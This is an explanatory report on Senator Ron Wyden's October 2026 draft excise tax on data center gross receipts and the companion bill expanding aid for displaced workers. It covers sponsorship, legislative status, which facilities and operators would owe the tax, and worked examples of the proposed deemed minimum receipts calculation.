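# Senator Wyden's October 2026 proposal to tax data centers and fund aid for displaced workers

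## What Wyden released on October 23, 2026

On October 23, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the top Democrat on the US Senate Finance Committee, published a draft law to tax data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind artificial intelligence and most online services. The draft, which Wyden's office calls the data center tax package, would raise money by putting a new excise tax on companies that operate data centers and making them ineligible for several federal tax breaks. Wyden says the excise tax is meant to pay for help to workers, particularly those who lose their jobs as employers adopt AI. That help would require separate spending programs, and a second draft Wyden released the same day would expand unemployment insurance and create new payments for displaced workers.

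An excise tax is a tax on a particular good, service or activity rather than on income, such as the federal taxes on gasoline and cigarettes. Most of what is known about this one comes from the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, a five-page white paper dated August 6, 2026. In the August design, the tax applies to gross receipts, which are everything a business takes in from sales before subtracting costs. For a business with high costs, this is very different from an income tax. Suppose a data center sells $100 million of computing in a year and has $90 million of deductible costs. The 21 percent federal corporate income tax applies to the $10 million of profit and comes to $2.1 million. A 1 percent gross receipts tax (a rate chosen only for illustration) applies to the whole $100 million and comes to $1 million, which the company would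 owe even if it made no profit.

The staff expected most of the burden to fall on hyperscalers, the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, that build and run data centers on the largest scale.

### The two drafts and their backers

Wyden announced both drafts in one press release, the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), but they are separate texts with different lists of sponsors.

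| | Data center tax package | Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Taxes data center operators and ends some of their tax breaks | Expands unemployment insurance and adds payments for displaced workers |
| Senators named in the release | Wyden | Wyden, Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet, Elizabeth Warren |
| Endorsements named in the release | None | National Employment Law Project, Economic Security Project, Employ America |
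| Documents | Draft text; one-page summary with technical description | Draft text; one-page summary with section-by-section description; statements of support |

The release lists Bennet of Colorado, Warren of Massachusetts, and Schumer of New York, the Senate Democratic leader, as cosponsors of the worker bill. Its sentence on the tax names only Wyden, who "is also releasing" the text. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, also listed the three cosponsors under the worker bill and described the tax as a separate package that Wyden had proposed. Bramwell (2026), in *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*, likewise treated the tax as one of two proposals.

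A press release is thin evidence about the views of people it leaves out, so Schumer, Bennet and Warren may not oppose the tax. But their names on the worker bill aren't evidence that they support it either. There is particular reason not to assume Warren's support, because she had floated a different tax, according to *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges*, an August report from the Washington news outlet NOTUS. Her tax would apply to the energy that data centers consume, while Wyden's would apply to receipts.

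The worker bill builds on the Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act, which Wyden and Bennet had already introduced in Congress. The tax design is newer and first appeared in August.

### Why "introduced" is the wrong word

In October, Wyden was the ranking member of the Senate Finance Committee, meaning its most senior member from the minority party. The committee writes the Senate's tax legislation and handles unemployment insurance, so it has jurisdiction over both drafts. A ranking member has staff who can draft laws and publish papers in the minority's name. He can question witnesses, offer amendments in committee, and, like any senator, introduce bills. He cannot schedule a committee hearing or vote on his bill, because the chair, who was a Republican in October, controls the agenda. A ranking member's tax proposal is therefore closer to a plan for a future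 majority than to a bill about to advance.

The tax text is also still a discussion draft, meaning legislative text that a lawmaker publishes for comment before formally introducing it. Wyden can change any of it without a vote until he introduces it by filing it with the Senate, which would then give it a number and normally refer it to a committee. By contrast, the U.S. Congress' *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), a narrower measure, was introduced on July 21, 2026, as S. 5054. It would exclude AI data centers from one of the tax breaks that Wyden also targets.

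Some news coverage blurred the distinction between a draft and an introduced bill. The summary line of CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) said Wyden was introducing the unemployment bill that Friday. Blake opened with the same verb but wrote near the end of the article that the proposals were "currently draft legislation". The committee's wording is more reliable because its staff know what they filed, and its release describes both documents as "draft legislative text". The release may have caused some of the confusion by describing the worker bill as "co-sponsored", a word that normally applies to bills already introduced. It gives no bill number for either draft, and none was known in early December 2026.

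### From the August white paper to the October text

The Democratic staff published their white paper on August 6, asked for comments by August 31, and promised a discussion draft in the fall, which they released on schedule.

The staff began the paper by stating that data center construction in the United States had quadrupled in four years and that hyperscalers were set to spend roughly $700 billion on data centers in 2026. The $700 billion figure is an August projection. The staff did not separate American from foreign spending, although the tax they proposed was mainly for data centers in the United States. The figure also covers spending to build and equip data centers, whereas a gross receipts tax applies to revenue, so multiplying it by a tax rate would not estimate what the tax would raise.

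The staff also described harms to the places where data centers are built. They wrote that developers buy land near major markets, land that could have been used for housing, and that redevelopment projects and new factories stall because data centers absorb the investment money and skilled labor. They listed demand for water in regions already short of it, persistent noise, the rezoning of farmland, and higher energy prices for families, farms and small businesses.

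The last concern is jobs. The staff argued that much of the construction serves technologies that "could lead to substantial workforce upheaval", and that the country had been unprepared for the labor effects of earlier technological shifts. Unlike noise and water use, which come from the buildings, job losses would come from what employers do with the software that runs inside them. The staff argued that addressing all of these problems will take new public money, and that the companies that build and benefit from data centers are the logical ones to provide it.

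The paper gives weak support for its account of the problem. Its only footnote cites the statute that supplies its definition of a data center, so a reader cannot trace the spending figure or check the claims about housing and factories. On jobs, the staff wrote "could", and that caution was justified. Blake reported in late October that AI had not yet caused major displacement and that the job cuts linked to it were concentrated in the technology industry. The public worry is better documented. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC that Blake cites, nearly 80 percent of Americans called protecting workers in the age of AI extremely or very important. A May Gallup poll that NOTUS cites found 7 in 10 opposed to data center construction near them.

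The Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff wrote that their proposals would not end data center development or endanger American leadership in AI, and that companies were building so eagerly that they no longer needed tax incentives. Wyden differed from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who wanted to halt construction until the government had put safeguards on AI in place. NOTUS counted roughly half a dozen competing Democratic approaches at the time. The staff also wrote that the tax would add to, rather than replace, other tax increases that Democrats favor, such as a higher corporate income tax rate.

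Reactions to the proposal were divided. The day after publication, *Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (Roundtable Weekly, 2026), in the real estate industry's newsletter, objected that assets in data centers would face slower write-offs than the same assets used for other purposes. Analysts outside the industry raised a similar concern. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* surveyed analysts from across the policy spectrum and found a common theme in tax neutrality, the principle that the tax code should not favor or punish one kind of investment over another. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group with more than a million members and supporters, wrote to Wyden on the day of the deadline to applaud the effort to hold the industry accountable.

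The committee's October release names research and development tax credits among the breaks to be removed. The August list did not include them, though the staff had left room for additions. The October release is also more definite about how the money would be used. In August the staff were still asking for comments on that question, and recorded only Wyden's view that "a priority" should be direct aid to people harmed by the adoption of AI. NOTUS reported then that his office had not decided where the money would go. The heading of the October release describes an excise tax "to Fund Worker Assistance".

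### The position in December 2026

In late October, Blake wrote that the drafts were unlikely to advance in the Republican-controlled Finance Committee. Democrats then won the Senate on November 3, eleven days after the release, according to CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026). They gained nine seats, and from January 2027 their caucus will have 56 members, including two independents, against 44 Republicans. OPB's *Democrats will try to roll back Medicaid cuts, stop tariffs* (2026) described Democrats as in control of Congress and Wyden as poised to chair the Finance Committee. As chair, he could schedule hearings on his drafts and bring them to a committee vote, which he could not do in October.

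The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill it has not passed expires then. If S. 5054 is among them, its sponsor would have to reintroduce it under a new number and restart the legislative process. Wyden's drafts will not expire if he has not introduced them by then, and he can file the same text, or a revised one, in the new Congress.

The Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to begin in the House of Representatives, so the Senate would probably have to attach a data center tax to a bill that the House had already passed. Fifty-six votes would also fall short of the 60 that the Senate normally requires to end debate on a bill, unless the new majority changes that rule. Democrats could avoid that requirement through budget reconciliation, which allows the Senate to pass many tax and spending changes by simple majority, but President Trump could still veto the bill.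 Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, or 67 votes in a full Senate, so at least eleven Republicans would have to join a united Democratic caucus.

As of early December, neither the White House nor Republican leaders on the Finance Committee were known to have responded publicly to the October drafts. The closest evidence of Republican views concerns other measures. In August, NOTUS reported Republican warnings that slower data center growth could give China an advantage in AI. CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026) covered a Republican-led attempt in September to protect households from energy costs attributed to data centers. One Democratic senator blocked the bill because he thought it was too weak. Some Republicans therefore accept that data centers can impose costs on other people, but that bill dealt with energy costs and isn't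 evidence that they support a new tax.

During debate in November over a bipartisan bill on permits, Senate Republicans blocked a vote on Wyden's amendment to ban data centers on public lands, according to Common Dreams' *Wyden Denounces Senate GOP for Blocking Effort to Ban Data Centers* (2026), published on November 19. The amendment had the same aim as a bill Wyden announced on September 30 in his office's *Wyden Introduces Bill to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands* (2026). Neither measure is part of the tax package, and the dispute was about where companies may build.

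Wyden's plans for the tax are less clear than his new powers. The day after the election, he set out a committee agenda centered on affordability for families and closer oversight of corporations and special interests, according to Elmer (2026), in *Sen. Wyden outlines Democratic Finance Committee agenda for upcoming Congress*. Five days later, OPB's headline listed his priorities as reversing cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and stopping tariffs. A data center tax could fit under corporate oversight or fund other Democratic plans, but it would compete with Medicaid and tariffs for the committee's time.

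## Which data centers and companies would owe the tax

Whether a company would owe the excise tax depends on the type of facility, whether an exclusion applies, whether the company operates the facility, and where the facility is. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff addressed each point in August. The committee's October release repeats only that the tax falls on data center operators, and gives no definition, exclusion or size limit. The rules below are therefore from August, and the October draft may have changed any of them.

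### What counts as a data center

The staff started from the federal definition in 42 USC 17112. A data center is a facility that primarily contains electronic equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information, and that uses environmental controls, such as cooling, to keep the equipment working. It can be a separate building or part of a larger one. Congress wrote this definition in 2007 for a voluntary energy-saving program. Whether a particular room qualified mattered little there, but it could change how much tax a company owes.

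The definition sets no minimum size, and the facility can be a single room. Read literally, it covers a server room in an office tower, even though the tower itself does not "primarily" contain servers. It also covers a telephone company's switching center, a university's supercomputer and a warehouse of bitcoin-mining machines. The Democratic staff acknowledged that the definition alone would be broad, and said they would develop exceptions to keep the tax on data centers "as commonly understood".

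The definition also doesn't mention AI. Senator Mark Warner's S. 5054, a narrower bill already before the U.S. Congress, covers only "AI data centers". Under Wyden's August design, a data center that handles airline bookings would owe the tax on the same terms as one that trains AI models. This makes the tax easier to enforce, because companies can move servers from one kind of work to another, and a tax limited to AI would require the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to know what the servers had been used for. But the tax would also reach companies with little connection to the job losses Wyden wants to address.

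Both new and existing data centers would owe the tax. Equipment and buildings from before 2024 would get some relief, except at the largest companies. The headline of Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026) could suggest that the tax applies only to new buildings. The staff did write that new data centers would bear most of the tax, and they proposed ending the separate tax breaks only for new construction.

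### The three exclusions

The first exclusion is for internet infrastructure, a term the Democratic staff did not define. It would presumably cover the stations where undersea cables come ashore and the exchanges where networks pass traffic to each other. Content delivery sites, whose servers keep copies of popular videos and web pages close to users so that they load quickly, are harder to classify. They are part of how the internet works, but they also store and process data for paying customers. Some of the largest cloud companies run these sites, so a broad exclusion would exempt part of those companies' business.

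The second exclusion is for small corporate IT operations that a business owns directly and uses to serve its own workforce. The business must not sell AI services, cloud computing or anything comparable. This last condition applies to the whole company, so a cloud company's server room for staff email could not qualify, even if an insurer's identical room could.

The Tax Foundation, a think tank that studies tax policy, has criticized another part of the package on similar grounds. It argued that limiting write-offs for data center equipment, as Wyden and Warner each propose, would "draw arbitrary lines" around types of companies and investments. The exclusion for corporate IT also draws such a line, but its condition stops a cloud company from describing commercial equipment as internal when it uses the same servers for its employees and its customers.

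The line is harder to defend for companies that sell a little software alongside something else. For example, a tractor manufacturer might sell farmers a subscription that analyzes data from their fields. If that counts as a "comparable" line of business, the manufacturer would lose the exclusion for all its server rooms, including the one that runs its payroll. Congress could avoid this by disregarding technology sales below a certain share of a company's revenue, but the staff did not propose that. They also didn't say whether "directly owned" refers to the servers or the room. If it refers to the room, the many companies that rent their offices could lose the exclusion even if they own their servers.

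The third exclusion is for small local data center operators that do not sell data center services to a hyperscaler. Without this condition, a hyperscaler could buy computing from dozens of small exempt companies instead of building its own taxable site. The staff gave no figure for "small" or geographical test for "local". In its August comments, Public Citizen asked the committee to define small and medium data centers. It also proposed that operators register with the IRS to keep hyperscalers from exploiting the exclusion.

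"Hyperscaler" also needs a definition. For calculating the tax, the staff suggested thresholds for very large companies, such as $25 billion in data center assets or $2 billion in annual spending on data center services, but they did not say whether the same figures would decide who counts as a hyperscaler. The definition matters most for AI developers that rent their computing. If such a developer is not a hyperscaler, a small operator could lease its whole building to the developer and remain exempt, even though AI is the main reason for the proposal.

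None of the three exclusions mentions universities, hospitals or government agencies. The corporate IT exclusion refers to businesses, and a university supercomputer may be neither small nor only for the university's employees. The staff said they would keep working on the definition, so they may have intended to deal with such cases later.

### When the owner, operator and user are different

One company often owns a data center building, a second runs it, and a third uses the computers. In the August design, the operator owes the tax. The Democratic staff described the operator as the party that is responsible for running and maintaining the data center and its facilities and can sell the data center's services. The operator is often the legal owner, but if the owner has handed those roles to another company, that company owes the tax.

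The operator only has to be able to sell the services. A company that keeps all of a data center's computing for itself still meets the description, because it could sell that computing to outsiders. Without this wording, hyperscalers could argue that the data centers behind their own search engines and chatbots have no operator.

A data center's customers would not owe the tax, even if they rent every server in it. A very large customer could change how the IRS calculates the operator's bill, and the operator might raise prices to pass the cost on, but the operator would still file the return.

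The rule is less clear when two companies share the operator's role. In a colocation center, the building's owner supplies space, electricity, cooling and security, while tenants bring their own servers. The owner maintains the facility and sells the use of it. Tenants maintain their servers and may use them to sell cloud computing, so either company could plausibly be the operator. The staff wrote that liability shifts when the owner is not the party operating the data center "and/or selling the services" of it. They did not say who pays if one company operates the data center and another sells its services. If both owed the tax, some of the same money would be taxed twice, because the tenant's prices have to cover its rent.

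### Data centers abroad and in space

Liability for data centers on the ground depends on where the building is. The August tax applies to data centers in the United States, so a German company with a site in Virginia would owe it. The Democratic staff mentioned no exemption for services sold to foreign customers from an American site.

The staff left open what to do about foreign data centers that serve the American market. An American company's site in Canada, for example, could sell computing to customers in Ohio. Exempting such sites would give companies a reason to build abroad, but the staff were unsure how strong a reason. They wrote that any rule should consider the American lead in advanced data centers and the non-tax barriers that might stop companies from moving. They did not name those barriers, but plausible examples are American export controls on advanced chips and contracts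 that require a customer's data to stay in the country.

The staff were much firmer about data centers in space. The rocket companies Blue Origin and SpaceX have proposed building millions of them in orbit, according to Nextgov. Liability would depend on where the customer is, so the tax would cover any service that orbiting data centers provide to American customers. It would therefore cover computing that a customer in Ohio buys from orbit, but might not cover computing the customer buys from Canada.

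An operator might try to avoid the tax by claiming that its satellite is not an American asset, perhaps because it is registered in another country. The staff's answer was a withholding tax, which the customer deducts from its payment and sends to the government. Because the customer is in the United States, the IRS can collect the tax even if it cannot easily reach the operator. The same method could work for data centers in Canada or Ireland, so difficulty collecting the tax probably wasn't why the staff hesitated about foreign sites.

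Withholding would still be difficult. The staff gave no rate for it. A customer that buys from a cloud company with computers both on the ground and in orbit also may not know which computers did the work. The cloud company would have to report where the work was done, or the IRS would need a formula for dividing the payment.

### Five cases

The table applies the August rules to five common arrangements, assuming that all the sites are in the United States.

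| Case | Who would probably owe the tax | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A hyperscaler's own site | The hyperscaler | Which of its sites are internet infrastructure |
| A cloud company renting to an AI lab | The cloud company | Who the operator is if the lab runs the machines |
| A landlord leasing a bare building | The tenant that runs the data center | How much a landlord can do before it becomes the operator |
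| A bank's server room | No one, if the room qualifies as corporate IT | What "small" means, and whether serving customers is allowed |
| A small regional operator with one hyperscaler customer | The operator | Whether one contract exposes all of its revenue |

Suppose Google owns and runs a data center that it uses only for its own search engine. Google would owe the tax, because the site meets the definition and Google is too large and sells too much cloud computing to qualify for either of the size-based exclusions. Putting the building in a separate property company would not change this, because the site's operator owes the tax. The amount is harder to determine, since Google does not charge itself for searches and the site has no sales to outsiders. The August design addresses this by setting a minimum level of taxable receipts for the largest companies.

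**A cloud company renting to an AI lab.** Some cloud companies, known as neoclouds, specialize in renting out computing for AI. A neocloud that runs its own data center and rents all of it to one AI lab would owe the tax on what the lab pays. The lab arguably sells the data center's services, since it sells access to AI models that run there. But it does not maintain the site, and under the August description an operator must do both. If the lab's own engineers ran the servers and the neocloud handled only the power and cooling, the arrangement would resemble colocation, with the same doubt about which company is the operator.

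A landlord that supplies only walls, a roof and a grid connection doesn't run a data center. The tenant that installs the cooling and servers does, and it would owe the tax. But some landlords also install the cooling, and others employ the technicians who keep the building running day and night. At some point the landlord becomes responsible for "operation and maintenance", and the August paper doesn't specify where. Suppose a landlord collects $20 million a year in rent and its tenant uses the building to sell $200 million a year of computing. At an illustrative rate of 1 percent, the tax would be $200,000 if the landlord were the operator and $2 million if the tenant were. The two companies could then have a reason to write their contract so that the landlord appears to be the operator.

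A small server room that a bank owns and uses for staff email and payroll fits the corporate IT exclusion almost perfectly. But most banks also use their computers to run customers' accounts, card payments and mobile apps. It is debatable whether those computers "serve the business's workforce", since millions of customers use them as well as bank employees. Under a strict reading of the exclusion, many banks, retailers and airlines would be subject to the tax, which seems contrary to the staff's stated aim of leaving out ancillary operations.

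Even a bank that fell outside the exclusion might owe nothing, because the tax applies to gross receipts and a server room that sells no computing has none. The minimum level of receipts would apply only if the bank met one of the thresholds for very large operators and customers. The bank might owe tax if it had placed its computers in a subsidiary that charges the rest of the group for using them. Those charges look like receipts, but the August paper does not specify whether payments within an ordinary corporate group count. If they do, two banks with the same equipment could owe different amounts because of their corporate structures.

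Suppose a small regional operator earns $10 million a year from its data centers, including $500,000 from a hyperscaler that rents a few racks. The company would probably be exempt without that contract, but the contract ends the exclusion because the Democratic staff set no minimum for how much an operator may sell to a hyperscaler. If all $10 million became taxable, a 1 percent tax would come to $100,000, or a fifth of the revenue from the contract. Many small operators would refuse the business or raise the price.

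Others might move the contract to a new company with the same owners and try to keep the exclusion for the old one. To stop this, the law would have to treat companies under common ownership as one operator. The kind of registration Public Citizen suggested would make such companies easier to find. Congress could also tax a small operator only on what it receives from hyperscalers. In this example, the tax would fall to $5,000, and the operator would have much less reason to turn the customer away or set up a second company.

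## How the excise tax would be calculated

Under the August design, most operators would reduce a data center's gross receipts for the year to account for equipment from before 2024, then multiply the result by the tax rate. The design also sets a minimum level of receipts for the largest companies and for sites that mainly serve them, because their recorded sales may bear little relation to what their computing is worth.

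### The rate and the start date

The tax rate and start date in the October proposal are unconfirmed. The Senate Finance Committee's release gives neither, and Blake's report three days later didn't mention them. The draft text may well specify both.

In August the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff proposed only a "low single-digit rate". That could mean 1 percent to perhaps 4 percent, or $10 million to $40 million on receipts of $1 billion. The Washington Examiner's *Top Democrat proposes excise tax on data centers, including in space* noted that the plan didn't specify how much data centers would pay. Deloitte's *Tax News & Views Capitol Hill briefing* (2026), published the day after the white paper, said Wyden had released no statutory language. The calculations below use 3 percent as an illustration, a rate that comes from neither the August nor the October documents. At 1 percent,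 each tax bill would be a third as large.

The staff didn't give a start date in August either. Their 2024 cutoff determines how much relief older equipment gets, not when the tax begins. The start date would matter most to operators that have already signed long fixed-price leases, since they may be unable to pass on a tax that neither side expected.

Virginia already has its own tax on the electricity that data center operators consume. According to an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight (Wingfield, 2026), the rate is $0.011 per kilowatt-hour from July 1, 2026, through June 30, 2028, and the state will collect no more than $600 million a year. A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year and would owe about $9.6 million, unless the cap reduced its bill. The operator can check its usage against its electricity meter. Wyden's August design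 starts instead from receipts, which some of the largest data centers don't have.

### Why receipts are hard to measure

A company that sells computing to unrelated customers can add up its invoices to find the taxable amount. But a company that runs its own AI service in its own data center doesn't bill itself for the computing, and the price its customers pay for the service also covers software, research and support staff. If the tax applied only to stated sales of computing, this company would owe nothing. A rival that rented identical machines from an independent operator would probably bear some of the tax through its rent. The tax would then favor companies large enough to build their own data centers, which are the companies the staff most wanted to tax.

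A data center operator can also sell computing to a company it partly owns. If the computing is worth $500 million on the open market and the operator charges $300 million, the lower price saves $6 million in excise tax at a 3 percent rate. Underpricing does little to reduce income tax when both companies are American and profitable, because the $200 million missing from the seller's profit is added to the buyer's. A gross receipts tax applies only to the seller, so the $200 million is left out of the tax base. Underpricing also gives some value to the buyer's other shareholders, so it is most attractive when the operator owns nearly all of the buyer.

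Some companies use part of a data center themselves and lease the rest, sometimes to a direct competitor. The IRS could start from the lease price, but that price may be a poor guide to the value of the machines the company uses itself, which could be newer or better suited to AI.

The August paper also describes a hyperscaler that owns no part of the data center it uses. Before construction begins, it signs a contract guaranteeing that it will lease all of the servers and storage for many years. The builder can show that guarantee to a bank, borrow more cheaply and charge less rent than it would need without a committed tenant. The hyperscaler's credit rating in effect replaces part of the rent, and the operator's receipts don't include the value of that support. The hyperscaler could lower the stated rent further by financing the construction or supplying its own chips.

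### The deemed minimum

The staff's remedy was to estimate receipts from costs. They called the result deemed minimum gross receipts and compared the method to cost-plus transfer pricing, which sets the price one related company charges another at the seller's costs plus the profit an independent seller would normally earn.

The staff listed the ingredients but not the arithmetic. The costs would include a portion of what the site's buildings and equipment cost, and annual expenses such as rent, wages and electricity. The profit markup would reflect "the returns in the technology industry". One plausible formula is:

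**Deemed minimum gross receipts = (a share of asset cost + annual rent, wages and electricity) × (1 + markup)**

The staff gave no figure for the share or the markup, and they did not say whether the markup applies to every cost. The example below assumes a 20 percent share and a 10 percent markup on every cost. In it, a hyperscaler's site has $4 billion of assets, $300 million of annual costs and actual receipts of $1.0 billion.

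1. Twenty percent of the $4 billion asset cost is $800 million.
2. Adding the $300 million of annual costs gives $1.1 billion.
3. A 10 percent markup adds $110 million, for a deemed minimum of $1.21 billion.
4. The deemed minimum is larger than the actual receipts of $1.0 billion, so the tax applies to $1.21 billion.
5. At 3 percent, the tax is $36.3 million.

Without the minimum, the hyperscaler would owe $30 million, so the rule adds $6.3 million. If the hyperscaler used a site only for its own services, it would have no actual receipts there, so it would owe nothing under the ordinary calculation and $36.3 million under the minimum.

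The formula includes only a share of asset cost each year because buildings and equipment last for years, and counting the full $4 billion annually would tax the same purchase repeatedly. A 20 percent share spreads the cost over five years, which is plausible for servers but much too short for a building. Separate shares for buildings and equipment would be more accurate. If $1 billion of the assets were buildings counted at 4 percent, and the other $3 billion were equipment counted at 20 percent, the deemed minimum would fall to $1.034 billion and the tax to about $31 million. The staff also didn't say whether the count stops once it reaches the full purchase price. If it doesn't, a server that runs for eight years would be counted at 160 percent of its cost over that time.

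The August test compares actual and deemed receipts separately for each data center and each year, so a company cannot use a busy site to offset an underpriced one. For example, a company might have two sites that each have a deemed minimum of $1.2 billion, one with actual receipts of $1.5 billion and the other with $900 million. Its taxable receipts would be $2.7 billion, and it would owe $81 million at 3 percent. If the sites were tested together, it would have taxable receipts of $2.4 billion and owe $72 million.

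### Which sites the minimum would apply to

The staff proposed applying the minimum only to very large operators and to sites that mainly serve very large customers. In August, the thresholds they gave for each were still only examples of what the law could say.

A "massive data center operator" could be any business with more than $25 billion of data center assets. The minimum would apply to every data center that such a business owns, leases or operates. The staff measured assets by unadjusted basis, which is roughly what the company paid, without subtracting depreciation. This matters because federal law lets companies deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year it enters use. After that deduction the equipment's adjusted basis is zero, so by that measure a company with $100 billion of new servers could appear to own almost nothing.

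The hyperscalers would easily pass this threshold. They are projected to spend $700 billion in 2026, and a company that spent a twentieth of that, $35 billion, would cross it in a single year. As with the exclusion for small operators, Congress would have to count related businesses together. Otherwise a group with $60 billion of data centers could split them among three subsidiaries and keep each one below the threshold. The staff didn't say whether assets in other countries count.

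A "major data center payor" could be any taxpayer that spends at least $2 billion a year on data center services. The minimum would apply to any site where such a payor uses more than half of the services, even if the operator is fairly small. This rule could affect the landlords of a large AI lab that rents its computing and owns no data centers.

Operators would therefore need to know how much their customers spend elsewhere. For example, an operator might have $100 million of receipts, and costs that imply a deemed minimum of $120 million. If its main customer's total spending rose from $1.9 billion to $2 billion, the operator would owe another $600,000 at 3 percent, even if all the new spending went to other companies. Operators would probably ask large customers to disclose their spending and cover any extra tax.

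Customers could also arrange their purchases to stay under the 50 percent limit. A lab that spends $3 billion a year could rent 45 percent of each site it uses. Two large customers could split a building equally, so that neither uses more than half. Congress could prevent the second arrangement by combining the shares of all major payors at a site. It would also have to decide how to measure use, because a customer might occupy 40 percent of the floor space and account for 60 percent of the receipts.

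The staff would extend these rules to cases where the largest companies use financing, guarantees or similar arrangements to avoid owning a data center while effectively controlling it. This extension, meant to cover guaranteed leases, is the least precise part of the design. It would presumably cover a hyperscaler that guarantees the builder's loans and leases every server for 15 years. It might not cover one that lends a fifth of the construction cost and rents a third of the computing, and the August paper has no test for cases in between. The rule also seems to depend on the purpose of the arrangement, which the IRS would find harder to prove than its terms.

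### Relief for equipment from before 2024

The staff wrote that the current building boom was in "high-gear" by the end of 2023, and they proposed a lower tax for data centers with assets from before 2024. The reduction equals those assets' share of the site's total asset cost, again measured by unadjusted basis. In the staff's example, the tax falls by 20 percent for a data center with $1 million of assets that entered use in 2023 and $4 million that entered use in 2025.

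An independent operator with $100 million in receipts and the same 20 percent share would pay tax on $80 million. At 3 percent, it would owe $2.4 million instead of $3 million. This assumes the operator is below the $25 billion threshold and that no major payor uses more than half of its site, so the deemed minimum does not apply.

The relief is for "all but the largest actors", a phrase the staff did not define. The largest actors may be the companies above the $25 billion threshold, and losing the relief could cost them more than the deemed minimum does. If a fifth of the assets at the hyperscaler's site were from before 2024, the relief would save it about $7.3 million, while the minimum adds $6.3 million. It is also unclear whether a small operator would keep its relief if a major customer brought its site under the minimum.

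The reduction would shrink as a site grows. An operator with $20 million of old assets and $80 million of newer ones would get a 20 percent reduction. If it bought another $100 million of servers, the reduction would fall to 10 percent, even with all the old equipment still running. The reduction would not shrink just because the old assets aged, since unadjusted basis ignores depreciation. An operator might therefore keep obsolete servers running or plugged in to preserve its reduction.

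Cost is also an imperfect measure of how much of a site's income comes from old equipment. Customers generally pay more for newer chips, so old machines that make up 20 percent of the original cost might bring in only 5 percent of the receipts, yet the operator would still get 20 percent off. For a building, cost could instead understate the share, since a well-located site with a large grid connection may be worth far more than its owner paid for it.

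It is also unclear how the tax would treat existing data centers that are sold. Under ordinary tax rules, a company that buys used equipment generally treats it as newly placed in service, at the price it paid. If Congress applied that rule here, a data center built in 2015 would lose all its relief when it was sold, giving owners a reason not to sell. If Congress let the original dates carry over, each buyer would need the previous owner's purchase records. Operators that rent their buildings could need their landlords' records too, because the staff referred to the assets "in a data center" without limiting them to those the operator owns.

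### A possible credit between years

An annual minimum can overcharge a company whose receipts rise and fall. Suppose the hyperscaler's site, with its deemed minimum of $1.21 billion, actually took in $1.0 billion in the first year and $1.42 billion in the second. It would owe $36.3 million on the minimum and then $42.6 million on its actual receipts, for a total of $78.9 million. A site that took in $1.21 billion each year would have the same total receipts but owe only $72.6 million.

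The staff said they might consider a limited tax credit for a company that pays tax on the minimum in one year and on actual receipts in the next. A credit for the full $6.3 million difference would reduce the second tax bill to $36.3 million and make the two sites' taxes equal. New data centers could benefit most, since many of their costs begin before they have found all their customers.

As the staff described it, the credit would depend on the order of a company's good and bad years. A company would get no credit if a bad year followed a good one, or if its receipts took two years to recover. Congress could fix this by letting companies carry the credit forward for longer, or by averaging receipts over several years. Neither change would help a company that permanently underprices its computing much, because its actual receipts would never exceed the minimum, so it could never use the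 credit.

### Which inputs companies could dispute

Congress would set some of the inputs to the deemed minimum, and companies would report the rest. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time in the hyperscaler example, assuming a 3 percent tax throughout.

| Change | Deemed minimum | Tax due |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.21 billion | $36.3 million |
| Congress counts 15 percent of asset cost | $0.99 billion | $30.0 million, on actual receipts |
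| Congress counts 25 percent of asset cost | $1.43 billion | $42.9 million |
| Markup applies only to annual costs | $1.13 billion | $33.9 million |
| Markup is 43 percent | $1.57 billion | $47.2 million |
| Company reports 10 percent lower asset cost | $1.12 billion | $33.7 million |
| Company reports 10 percent lower annual costs | $1.18 billion | $35.3 million |

The share of asset cost matters a lot because data centers are so expensive to build. At about 15.2 percent, the deemed minimum equals the site's actual receipts, and any lower share has no effect on the site's tax. Companies that could not defeat the tax would have good reason to lobby for a low share.

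The markup is even more open to dispute. A 10 percent markup means that profit is about 9 percent of sales. If lawmakers based the markup on companies that keep 30 percent of their sales as profit, it would be about 43 percent. Hyperscalers could respond that those profits come from software and advertising, and that a business renting out buildings and servers earns less. Either comparison fits the phrase "returns in the technology industry", so the law would need to name a percentage or specify the comparison companies.

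Companies would have some control over the asset costs they report. Google, for example, designs some of its own AI chips. If a hyperscaler spends $400 million on chips that would have cost $1 billion from an outside supplier, its deemed minimum falls by $132 million and its tax by about $4 million. The company really has spent less, but two sites with equally valuable computing could owe different amounts. There would also be disputes over which assets belong to a data center. A power plant next door might serve the data center alone or sell electricity to the whole region, and a fiber line might connect several sites.

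Renting equipment would not by itself avoid the deemed minimum, because the staff included rent in annual expenses. Under the 20 percent assumption, a company that buys $1 billion of chips adds $200 million to its annual expenses. If it leases the same chips for $300 million a year, it adds $300 million. But it could lower the minimum by leasing the chips from a related company at an artificially low rent, or by buying electricity from its own power plant below the market price. The IRS would then have to judge prices between related companies, which the deemed minimum was supposed to make unnecessary.

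Wages are a smaller cost but are difficult to assign to individual sites. A technician who replaces servers clearly works for one site, while an engineer in Seattle may write software that manages 50 sites. A company could leave the engineer's salary out of every site's costs unless the rules specify how to divide it.

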